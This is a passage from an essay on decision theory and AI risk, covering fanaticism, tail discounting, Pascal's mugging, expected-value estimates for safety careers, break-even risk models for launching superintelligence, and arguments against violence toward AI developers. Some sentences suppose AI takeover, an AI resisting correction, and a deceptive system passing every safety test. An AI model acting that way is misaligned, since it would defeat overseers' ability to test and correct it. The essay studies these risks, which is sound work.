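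A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because near that limit another billion years of misery would count as hardly any worse. Someone in that position might take a large risk of adding those years for a small chance of escaping.

Even with a ceiling on value, a strange long shot can rank above a much safer option. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but can't completely rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose the records show a quadrillion good lives, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are false and the past was worth nothing. The utopians can either give everyone alive benefits worth 10 billion good lives in total, which works only if the records are true, or give a few people benefits worth 10 million, which works only if the conspiracy is real. On the N/(N + 100) scale, the second option is worth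 about ten times as much, because if the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another option is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. People sometimes justify maximizing expected value by pointing out that it works well over a long series of gambles. Monton replies that we live only once and don't have time for gains and losses to average out.

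Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that in moral decisions many people are taking gambles, and enough of them will eventually win. The reply works well for chances of one in a million. But if all 100 billion people ever born had taken a one in a googol gamble every second of their lives, almost certainly none would have won. For chances that small, the reply works only if the universe contains vastly more decision-makers, and Wilkinson thinks it plausibly contains infinitely many.

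The rule of ignoring tiny probabilities also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, starting from −1. If the highest number is 2 million, the average prize is about $1 million, but each number has a probability below one in a million. Someone who ignored all outcomes that improbable would have nothing left to consider. Similarly, we can count a 50% chance of ten happy years as one outcome, or split it into a vast number of improbable outcomes, one for each way the years might go.

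Tail discounting avoids this problem. For each option, we ignore the best and worst results up to a fixed probability at each end, except to break ties. With a cutoff of one in a million, we would ignore only about two numbers at each end of Pruss's game and still value it at about $1 million.

But any cutoff makes tiny differences in probability far too important. One good life with a probability just above the cutoff is worth more than 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it. The devil's argument also still works above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, someone should still give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

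Tail discounting also leaves people open to money pumps, as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out. Suppose a woman uses a cutoff of 1%. She has a 40% chance of getting to choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 2% chance of saving a million. If she gets the choice, she will take the gamble, because ignoring the best 1% of outcomes still leaves a 1% chance of saving a million. Before she knows whether she will get the choice, though, her chance of winning the gamble is only 0.8%, so she ignores it. She would therefore pay in advance to commit herself to saving the 100 if she gets the choice, even though she could choose to save them then without paying.

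Her preferences violate independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. If she prefers the gamble to saving 100 people, independence requires her to prefer a 40% chance of the gamble to a 40% chance of saving them. *On The Independence Axiom* describes independence as the condition that forces preferences to be linear in probabilities. Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to reject independence.

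### Small changes to ordinary probabilities

Real decisions seldom involve a choice between certainty and a tiny chance. In Tarsney's example of voting, your candidate may already have about a 50% chance of winning, and your vote raises it very slightly. If you stay home and watch television instead, you get a small benefit whoever wins.

Tail discounting counts the middle of the probability range in full, so a tiny change in probability there can still decide a choice. If your vote raises the chance of an excellent result from 50% to 50.0001%, a large enough benefit from that result will outweigh any fixed benefit from staying at home. People who dislike fanaticism will probably dislike this conclusion just as much.

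A stricter anti-fanatic could hold that a small enough change in probability never outweighs a certain benefit. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more person for certain to moving 1% of the probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. Suppose also that the world might turn out in 100 equally likely ways, and 1,000 people will survive in each.

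We offer to save one more person in every case, but 100 more people will die in case 1. She accepts because the extra person is certain to be saved, while the 100 deaths have only a 1% chance of happening. We then make the same offer with the 100 deaths in case 2, and so on through all 100 cases. By the end, each case has gained 100 survivors and lost 100, so she is back where she started, even though she thought every trade was an improvement.

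To avoid the circle, she would have to deny one of three very plausible claims: that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that things could always be better or worse than they are. With a limit of one in a million, she would make a million trades before returning to the start, so few people could exploit her, but her preferences would still be inconsistent.

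### A range of reasonable attitudes

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt permissivism, the view that reason requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. In its strongest form, permissivism rules out both extremes but lets people reasonably hold different views between them. Full fanaticism is irrational on this view because it leads people to choose the twofold ticket in the St Petersburg example, and strict anti-fanaticism is irrational because it gives people circular preferences.

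One reasonable option is to maximize expected utility with a ceiling on utility, which permissivists let people set wherever they like. Another is to have incomplete preferences, which means leaving some options unranked. Suppose you have no preference between saving 100 people for certain and a one in a trillion chance of a magnificent future. This differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent would prefer saving 101 people to the gamble, while you may find 101 just as hard to compare with it.

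Incomplete preferences can also lead people to a worse outcome through choices that each seem acceptable. You might give up the chance to save 100 people in order to take a gamble, then give up the gamble to save 99, which leaves one fewer person saved. You can avoid this by planning ahead to refuse the 99 if you give up the 100. Your earlier choices then limit what you can reasonably do later, even though you never ranked the gamble against saving either 100 or 99.

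Permissivists can move closer to fanaticism than to strict anti-fanaticism. A person can consistently rank any finite list of options by expected value, as long as she stops ranking this way somewhere before games with infinite expected value. But the strict anti-fanatic's preferences are already circular in a list of 100 trades, so no consistent person can share all of them.

The case for ruling out full fanaticism is weaker than the circle argument against strict anti-fanaticism, because it relies on games with infinitely many possible results, while the circle uses only finite numbers of people and cases. Someone who thinks infinite games have no bearing on finite choices could accept everything else and remain a fanatic.

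Uncertainty about ethics may also lead people back to fanaticism. Suppose you are 99% sure that value has a ceiling but give a 1% chance to a theory on which every extra good life counts equally. Beckstead and Thomas show that if you maximize expected utility across theories, then, given a plausible further assumption, your overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities under each theory. If utility has no ceiling under one of the theories, the sum has no ceiling either, so you will act as a fanatic whenever the prize is large enough. You could avoid this by acting only on the theory you think most likely, but then a theory with 49% of your credence might have no effect on your choices.

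Permissivism doesn't settle how high a person's ceiling should be. Suppose two people value lives saved equally up to a ceiling, and give almost no value to any beyond it. If the first person's ceiling is a trillion lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize is worth about one life at most to them. If the second person's ceiling is a googol lives, the same chance can be worth 10⁸⁸ lives. Under permissivism, both are reasonable, even if the second would let a billion people die for a chance that the first wouldn't give up two lives to get.

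## Whether AI risk is a case of tiny probability

The dispute over one-in-a-trillion chances matters to the debate about AI only if working on AI safety is a bet on a chance that small. Some critics think it is. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen likens prominent predictions of AI doom to the mugger's story. He would ask a mugger who claims to be an alien in need for evidence, because someone who pays every con artist will have no money left to help a real alien.

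The usual reply is that the mugger's story is absurdly unlikely, while estimates of AI catastrophe are often several percent. The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a lower chance, 0.38%, but people routinely insure against risks of even that size.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, objects that this reply uses the wrong probability. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance, by your estimate, that he is telling the truth, and the coin will decide the fate of ten trillion people. Paying would then save five people from hell in expectation,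 since the coin already had a 50% chance of landing heads. The stranger can point out that the risk of hell is 50%, but you would be giving up your wallet for a one in two trillion chance of changing the outcome.

So a high p(doom) isn't enough to distinguish working on AI safety from paying the mugger. That depends on whether the probability that the work makes a difference is high enough. A commenter replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what governments should do, and assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe for the world as a whole or the US government, but not for one person choosing a career.

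He thinks an individual's chances are high enough too, because almost everyone is within about four steps of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, since being four steps from a president gives most people very little influence over what the president does.

### One person's share

Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them accounts for a reduction of one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, that amounts to 8,000 lives saved per person in expectation.

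For comparison, GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that the most cost-effective programme it had studied saved a life for about $3,500. Someone who gave $10,000 a year to that programme for 40 years would save about 114 people. The safety researcher saves more lives in expectation if the 10,000 people together reduce the risk by more than about 0.014 percentage points.

The average can overstate what a new recruit would add. If the first 5,000 people took the most useful jobs and achieved 0.8 points of the one-point reduction in risk, the other 5,000 would save an expected 3,200 lives each. The one-point reduction is also a guess. If the whole field reduced the risk by only 0.001 points, the average researcher would save eight people in expectation and would have done more good by donating.

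People and governments often act on chances of one in a million or less. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one airline flight in a million, yet pilots regularly practise handling it in simulators. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, which is less than a one in a million chance per century, and governments still pay astronomers to look for asteroids that size. In an election with ten million voters, one vote might have between a one in ten million and a one in a million chance of deciding the result, but many people think voting is worthwhile because the result affects everyone.

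These comparisons show that a one in a million chance isn't too small to act on, but not that the figure for AI is right. Engineers can count engine failures and astronomers can count craters, but the researcher got one in a million by dividing a guess by 10,000. A probability that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand deserves more suspicion than an equally small one based on good data.

### The group or the individual

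Whether a probability looks negligible can depend on whether we consider actions one at a time or together. Suppose that crossing a road without looking has an eight-in-a-million chance of causing injury. Someone who ignored all risks below one in 100,000 would never look. If they crossed one road a day for 60 years, they would have about a 16% chance of getting hurt.

A commenter on Thornley's post makes a similar argument about AI. Suppose each of the 10,000 safety researchers could either save 100 people for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving all eight billion. If they all reject that chance as too small, they will save a million people but give up a 1% chance of saving everyone. Many people who would never take a one in a million gamble would think the 1% chance was worth letting those million people die.

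Considering many people together doesn't strengthen the case for paying the mugger the way it does for voting. Even if a million people paid a million muggers, the chance that any mugger had magic powers would still be tiny, because it depends mostly on whether magic exists at all. Working on AI safety is more like voting if people's efforts add up, but it resembles paying the muggers if the problem is so hard that even 10,000 people can't affect the outcome.

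A government deciding whether to fund the field should therefore consider the whole percentage point. An individual can't decide for the other 9,999 people, so she should consider what she would add to what they are likely to do. If her work is useful only as part of a large effort and nobody else joins, she may achieve nothing.

### What future people add

So far, we have counted only people alive today. In 2013, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point", or one in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Counting only people alive today, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. Bostrom's figure is higher because he assumes that at least ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live in the future, which is about what we get if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If people settled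 other galaxies and ran minds on computers, he thought the total could reach 10⁵².

| Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives, present people only | If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake | If 10⁵² future lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion | 10⁴⁶ |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million | 10⁴⁴ |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10²² |

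If the chance of making a difference is about one in a million, the case for a career in AI safety can hold even if we count only people alive today. If the chance is one in a trillion, the case has to count future people too. With 10⁵² lives at stake, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ has a higher expected value than saving everyone alive today, but an argument that relies on chances that small depends on fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain smaller one.

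Estimates of how much it costs to reduce extinction risk are too uncertain to tell us whether the case for reducing it depends on counting future people. Todd suggested in 2017 that $100 billion could reduce the risk by one percentage point. That would save people alive today for about $1,250 each, which is cheaper than GiveWell's best programme. In a more cautious example, Tarsney assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from biotechnology this century and supposes that $250 billion would reduce it to 0.099%. Saving people alive today would then cost about $3 million each. If 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, each dollar would save four lives.

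In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how someone could exploit these large numbers. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and the price of one more pint will keep its laboratory open. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the rest of the story is true at one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten people in expectation. He objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, but the pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys it.

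### If the danger never ends

Pascal's objection becomes much stronger if the danger continues indefinitely. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely should usually value preventing it less, because even if humanity survived this century, it would probably die out soon afterwards.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

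v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the ones after it, which comes to v/r. The value of the reduction is therefore

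f × r × v/r = f × v

The initial level of risk cancels out, so halving it from 20% to 10% is worth 50 years of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth five years when the risk is 20%, and 50 years when it is 2%.

If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20% per century, the researcher who reduces the risk by one in a million saves about 50,000 lives in expectation. That is about six times the figure for people alive today, but 1/200,000 of the ten billion lives that Bostrom's total implies.

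The result changes if later centuries are better or more populous. If value grows with the square of time, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, and reducing a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times as much. A high risk still weakens the argument. Without growth, even reducing the risk in every century from 20% to 18% would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

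Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worth their cost even if we count only the benefits to people alive today, and his argument does little to challenge those efforts. The researcher's 8,000 lives don't depend on what happens in later centuries.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk of extinction is high now also expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. On this view, called the time of perils hypothesis, preventing extinction now could secure a very long future.

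Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

The table shows the value, in present centuries, of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%. That value depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

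| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

People who make this argument need to explain why the danger will pass. They usually think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Thorstad finds three common explanations unconvincing. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has shown how that would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this treats consumption as the source of danger, while people worried about AI and engineered diseases think the danger comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth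 could probably reach Mars.

He leaves aside the explanation that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the danger. An AI that shared people's goals might prevent wars, pandemics and the release of hostile AI systems for as long as civilization lasts.

*Charting the precipice*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that this version of the argument may need. The first five are based on Carlsmith's report. Later premises include the claims that friendly AI could solve the other dangers and that the resulting future would be good, including for animals. Rethink Priorities doesn't estimate the probability of each premise, but thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. It warns that anyone who relies on this argument alone may have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%.

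If the 18 premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 1.8%. But that calculation may well be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. An AI capable of taking over the world would probably also be capable of preventing pandemics, so some premises make others more likely. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that some premises may not be necessary.

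Even a low credence that the danger will pass can make reducing extinction risk much more valuable. Suppose someone sees a 1% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%. By their estimate, reducing this century's risk to 18% would add an average of about 1.7 centuries to humanity's future, 17 times as much as if they were sure the risk would never fall. If the later risk were one in ten million per century, even a one in a million credence would more than double the value of the reduction. But at that credence, a researcher with a one in a million chance of preventing extinction would be acting on a one in a trillion chance of securing the long future.

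*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that no such tiny probabilities are needed. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that we know too little to be very confident about whether humanity will survive for a billion years. It also argues that a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1% per year that the economist Nicholas Stern used, since another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, humanity's expected future is about 5,500 years, compared with about 1,800 if we average the two risks first.

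Thorstad responds to the argument from low credences that several doubts can compound. Suppose preventing extinction initially looks 10¹⁵ times as valuable as helping people today. A one in 100,000 credence in the time of perils reduces the advantage to 10¹⁰, and doubts about whether the future will be good or whether we have the right moral theory may reduce it further. He also argues that a permanent fall in risk is a very specific prediction, so it should have a low prior and needs positive evidence.

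### When other decision theories agree

People who reject fanaticism may still have to accept some of these gambles. Tarsney argues that long shots often have the highest expected value in practice. Saving 100 million people is harder than saving 100, but it is the better gamble unless it is more than a million times harder. Very large successes sometimes happen. By some estimates, the plant scientist Norman Borlaug saved over a billion people from starvation.

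He then argues that many people who don't maximize expected value should make the same choices as those who do. Like Wilkinson's Indus Valley example, his argument combines stochastic dominance with our uncertainty about parts of the world we can't affect. If this uncertainty is wide enough and allows for extreme values, the option with the higher expected value also gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value.

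Tarsney gives a rough test for choosing between saving some people for certain and taking a small chance of an astronomically good future. We divide the number of people we could save for certain by the width of the middle half of our uncertainty about everything else, measured in lives. If the chance of the astronomical future is higher than the result, we should take the gamble.

Suppose that width is ten billion lives, which is plausible even if we count only humans who have already lived. Someone who could save 114 people by donating should then prefer any chance above about one in 88 million of bringing about an astronomically good future. The researcher has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction. If survival has a one in 100 chance of leading to such a future, her chance of bringing it about is one in 100 million, which is slightly too low. If we include animals and the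 width is a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about one in nine billion, and she should choose AI safety.

The argument assumes that value is the sum of how well every life goes, wherever and whenever it takes place. Someone who gives more weight to people close to them, or who thinks that unaffected lives have no bearing on the choice, can reject it. The argument also doesn't apply when the probability is small enough. For example, you might be carrying an undetected disease that could wipe out humanity. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, maximizing expected value could require you never to enter a restaurant again. Stochastic dominance doesn't require this because the chance is so small, so Tarsney's permissivists may still go to restaurants.

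### Helping or harming

All these calculations assume that safety work reduces the risk, but some of it may increase the risk. Research intended to make AI safer can also make it more useful, and so speed up its development. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects are making things worse, but they disagree about which ones. Thorstad mentions a similar problem with asteroids, where technology that could push one away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

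Suppose the researcher thinks her project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected value is 800 lives saved, a tenth of the earlier figure. If she swaps the two probabilities, the project has an expected loss of 800 lives. Enormous stakes make her decision more important, but they don't help her tell whether the project is more likely to help or harm.

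Adding more researchers doesn't necessarily solve this. If 10,000 researchers make independent mistakes, the good projects will probably outweigh the bad ones as long as each is more likely to help than to harm. But if they all rely on the same mistaken idea, they could raise the risk by a percentage point, which amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation.

In Balfour's dialogue, Pascal hopes that such worries will cancel out. The stranger warns him not to drive to a shop near an embassy, in case he hits a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a dangerous mood. The stranger answers that the two risks are unlikely to balance exactly, which was also the problem with trying to cancel out the original mugger's promise.

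Pascal has no practical way to find out which shop is safer for humanity. The AI researcher can look for evidence about her project, for example by asking how much it would help companies build more powerful systems. If she could learn for certain whether the project would help or harm humanity, and drop it if it would harm, the project's expected value would rise from 800 lives to 4,400.

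## From a probability to a drastic conclusion

Some people conclude from the probability they assign to catastrophe that governments should ban advanced AI, that companies should build it as fast as they can, or even that violence against AI developers would be justified. A probability alone can't support any of these conclusions. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 10% can reasonably want opposite policies if they disagree about how much good AI would do if it went well, or about how much extinction would destroy.

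### The break-even risk

Suppose that superintelligent AI would either go well or kill everyone, and that we must build it now or never. Let V be the value of the lives that people alive today would have without it, F the value of the future after them, and G whatever AI would add if it went well. Not building it is worth V + F. If p is the probability that it kills everyone, building it has a higher expected value when

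(1 − p) × (V + G + F) > V + F

which simplifies to

p < G / (V + G + F)

If AI would double the value of present lives and nothing else counts, then G = V and F = 0, so the break-even risk is 50%. If the future is worth 99 times as much as present lives and AI wouldn't improve it, the break-even risk is about 1%. A 10% risk is therefore low enough to justify building the AI if only present lives count, but too high if the future counts too.

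But counting future people lowers the break-even risk only if they would do nearly as well without AI. If AI would double the value of the future as well as of present lives, G rises to 100V and the break-even risk returns to 50%. F is smaller for anyone who expects humanity to die out soon from other causes.

### When AI brings wealth

Economists have estimated G using growth models. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises one by the economist Charles Jones, who asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

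To see why, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Running it for another year raises consumption by 10% in every later year, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. People should therefore keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption to them.

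Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them. If utility is logarithmic, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, but they have faced a 33% chance that AI would kill everyone. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, people should switch the AI off after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%.

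In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk worth accepting depends almost entirely on risk aversion. The last column of the table shows the results if we change one of their assumptions.

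| Risk aversion | Does utility have a ceiling? | Highest acceptable risk | If people today consume 50 times the minimum for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | No | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | Yes | 0.001% | 1.1% |

They prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, because most estimates for individuals are above 1. At that level, raising the growth rate under AI from 5% to 40% increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

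The acceptable risk is only 0.28% because, in the model, people's lives are already almost as good as wealth could make them. Utility is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts their utility at 99.5% of its maximum. If they consumed only 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about thirty times higher. The case for caution at a risk of 1% or 5% therefore depends on how good we judge life to be now, as well as on risk aversion.

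Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With consumption growing by 30% a year, this would set them back only about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, the 87.5% is the value of removing the whole risk, and it doesn't measure how much risk another billion dollars would remove.

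### When AI brings longer lives

Bostrom gets a very different answer by counting years of life instead of consumption. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist matter, and they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. So V is 40, G is 1,360 and F is 0, and the break-even risk is 97%.

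The difference between 0.28% and 97% comes from what each calculation counts in G and F, not from any disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of G in their main calculations, and Bostrom leaves future generations out of F. If the future without superintelligence were worth 1,000 times the remaining lives of people today, and AI wouldn't improve it, his 97% would fall to 3.3%. It would instead fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years to each life, or to 44% if people discounted later years by 3% a year.

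His paper is mainly about when to launch superintelligence, since waiting may make AI safer. The table shows how long to wait, assuming a 3% discount rate. The yearly safety improvement is relative, so at 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year.

| Yearly improvement in safety | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
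| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 97 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

Many of the waits are short because people keep dying while they wait. The calculation changes if we care about humanity's survival rather than individual lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the other dangers that could end humanity before then. It finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher one.

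Suppose the risk of launching AI is 20% now and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, without discounting, people who care only about those alive today should launch after eight months, when the risk is still about 19%. Now suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that successful AI would remove nearly all of them. People who care only about humanity's survival should then wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1%.

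The eight-month wait also depends on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average life expectancy. But he also says 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. Most people alive today are fairly young, and their deaths are decades away. With a realistic death rate, the best wait in this example is roughly a decade, even for people who care only about those alive today.

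People's interests also differ. With the same 10% yearly improvement, a patient with a life expectancy of five years should accept a risk of up to 65% rather than wait. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes AI would give everyone, so they can wait much longer.

Bostrom suggests that developers move quickly until they have AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

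In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that any earlier generation could have used this reasoning to gamble humanity's existence on a slim hope of immortality. Others pointed out that people alive today care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to the person-affecting view than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, though he wouldn't argue that the view is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

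### Where Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Their conclusion doesn't depend on caring more about future generations. If the risk is 99%, launching superintelligence now gives people alive today an average of 14 more years instead of 40, so not launching is better by Bostrom's formula. If the risk is 95%, they get an average of 70 years, and launching is better by the same formula if the only alternative is never launching it.

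If waiting is possible, the exact level of a high risk matters less than how quickly it falls. If safety improves by 50% a year, raising the initial risk from 50% to 99% adds only one year to the wait. If the initial risk is 99%, slowing the improvement from 50% a year to 1% adds 92 years. A pessimist who thinks progress on safety is very slow can derive a near-ban from Bostrom's table.

They also disagree about how much researchers can learn from a finished system. Growiec and Prettner cite Yudkowsky and Soares for the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try, because an AI that has taken over won't let anyone correct it. Bostrom expects rapid progress from testing the real system before deployment. In his model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe at that moment, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly until safety work improves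 them. But a system skilled at deception might pass every test. If most of the danger comes from such systems, the pause after AGI would achieve much less than Bostrom expects.

Their views of a long pause differ too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time to genetically engineer exceptionally intelligent people who could help build AI safely. Bostrom worries that a pause would push development into secret or military projects, or require a system of control that made the world more totalitarian. Computer chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively when it ended. If the pause never ended, people alive today would lose the chance of much longer lives, and humanity would lose whatever protection AI could offer against other dangers.

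The disagreement about whose lives count matters most when the risk is moderate. At 20%, it can make the difference between waiting eight months and waiting 29 years. At 99%, with little progress on safety, both ways of counting favour waiting.

### A delay of six weeks

Companies can also take much smaller steps. Suppose one leading company delayed training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. Suppose also that, because its rivals carried on, this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two and a half days.

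We can compare this with the deaths from delay that worry Bostrom. Suppose superintelligence also arrived two and a half days later, and that it would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 425,000 people would die in the meantime, the same number we would expect to lose from a 0.005 percentage point increase in the risk of extinction. So even on this extreme assumption, someone who puts the risk at 20% should support the delay if the extra safety work lowers the risk by more than about 0.005 percentage points, or one part in 4,000. Whether the work achieves that depends on how the company uses the time.

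### From a high credence to violence

An individual can't impose a ban, and someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may feel that only desperate measures are left. In April 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Whatever the attacker believed, the argument that a high p(doom) justifies violence fails even if we accept that probability and judge actions only by their consequences.

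Violence is very unlikely to stop AI. Thousands of people at many companies in several countries are developing it. Hurting or frightening some of them wouldn't remove the knowledge, computers or money that make the work possible, so other people would carry on.

Violence is much more likely to make things worse. Bostrom lists extremism among the ways campaigning for a pause could backfire. If some people became violent, attitudes to AI might become so polarised that governments could no longer pass careful safety laws. He also worries that AI companies under pressure would unite against safety researchers. An attack would give companies a good reason to become more secretive and would make peaceful critics easier to dismiss.

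Suppose, very generously, that an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 1 in 10 chance of raising it by a tenth of a point by discrediting everyone who wants AI regulated. The expected increase in risk would be ten times the expected reduction, even before counting the harm to the victims. The result is the same whether the attacker's p(doom) is 10% or 90%.

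Expecting an early end can also make people careless about the consequences. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not be around to enjoy later benefits. Someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction every year will give harm ten years from now less than 3% of its full weight. Lasting damage to public trust in the AI safety movement may then seem unimportant, even though people will have to live with all of it if the forecast is wrong.

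The attacker's mistakes are also likely to be connected, because the same person has judged that catastrophe is near, that no lawful action will work and that violence will help. If that person's judgment is poor, all three conclusions may be wrong. Friends who share the belief offer little protection, since groups can strengthen such beliefs without new evidence.

It also matters how often people wrongly conclude that violence would prevent a great disaster. Suppose that among people who fear such a disaster, one in 10,000 reaches this conclusion wrongly and one in a million reaches it correctly. Then about 99% of those who reach it are mistaken, and they may feel just as certain as the few who are right. Reaching this conclusion is therefore a strong reason to suspect your own reasoning.

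### Acts that no calculation can justify

Many people would reject violence even if the calculation favoured it. In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and giving them the visitor's organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do this because the visitor has a right not to be killed, even to save more lives.

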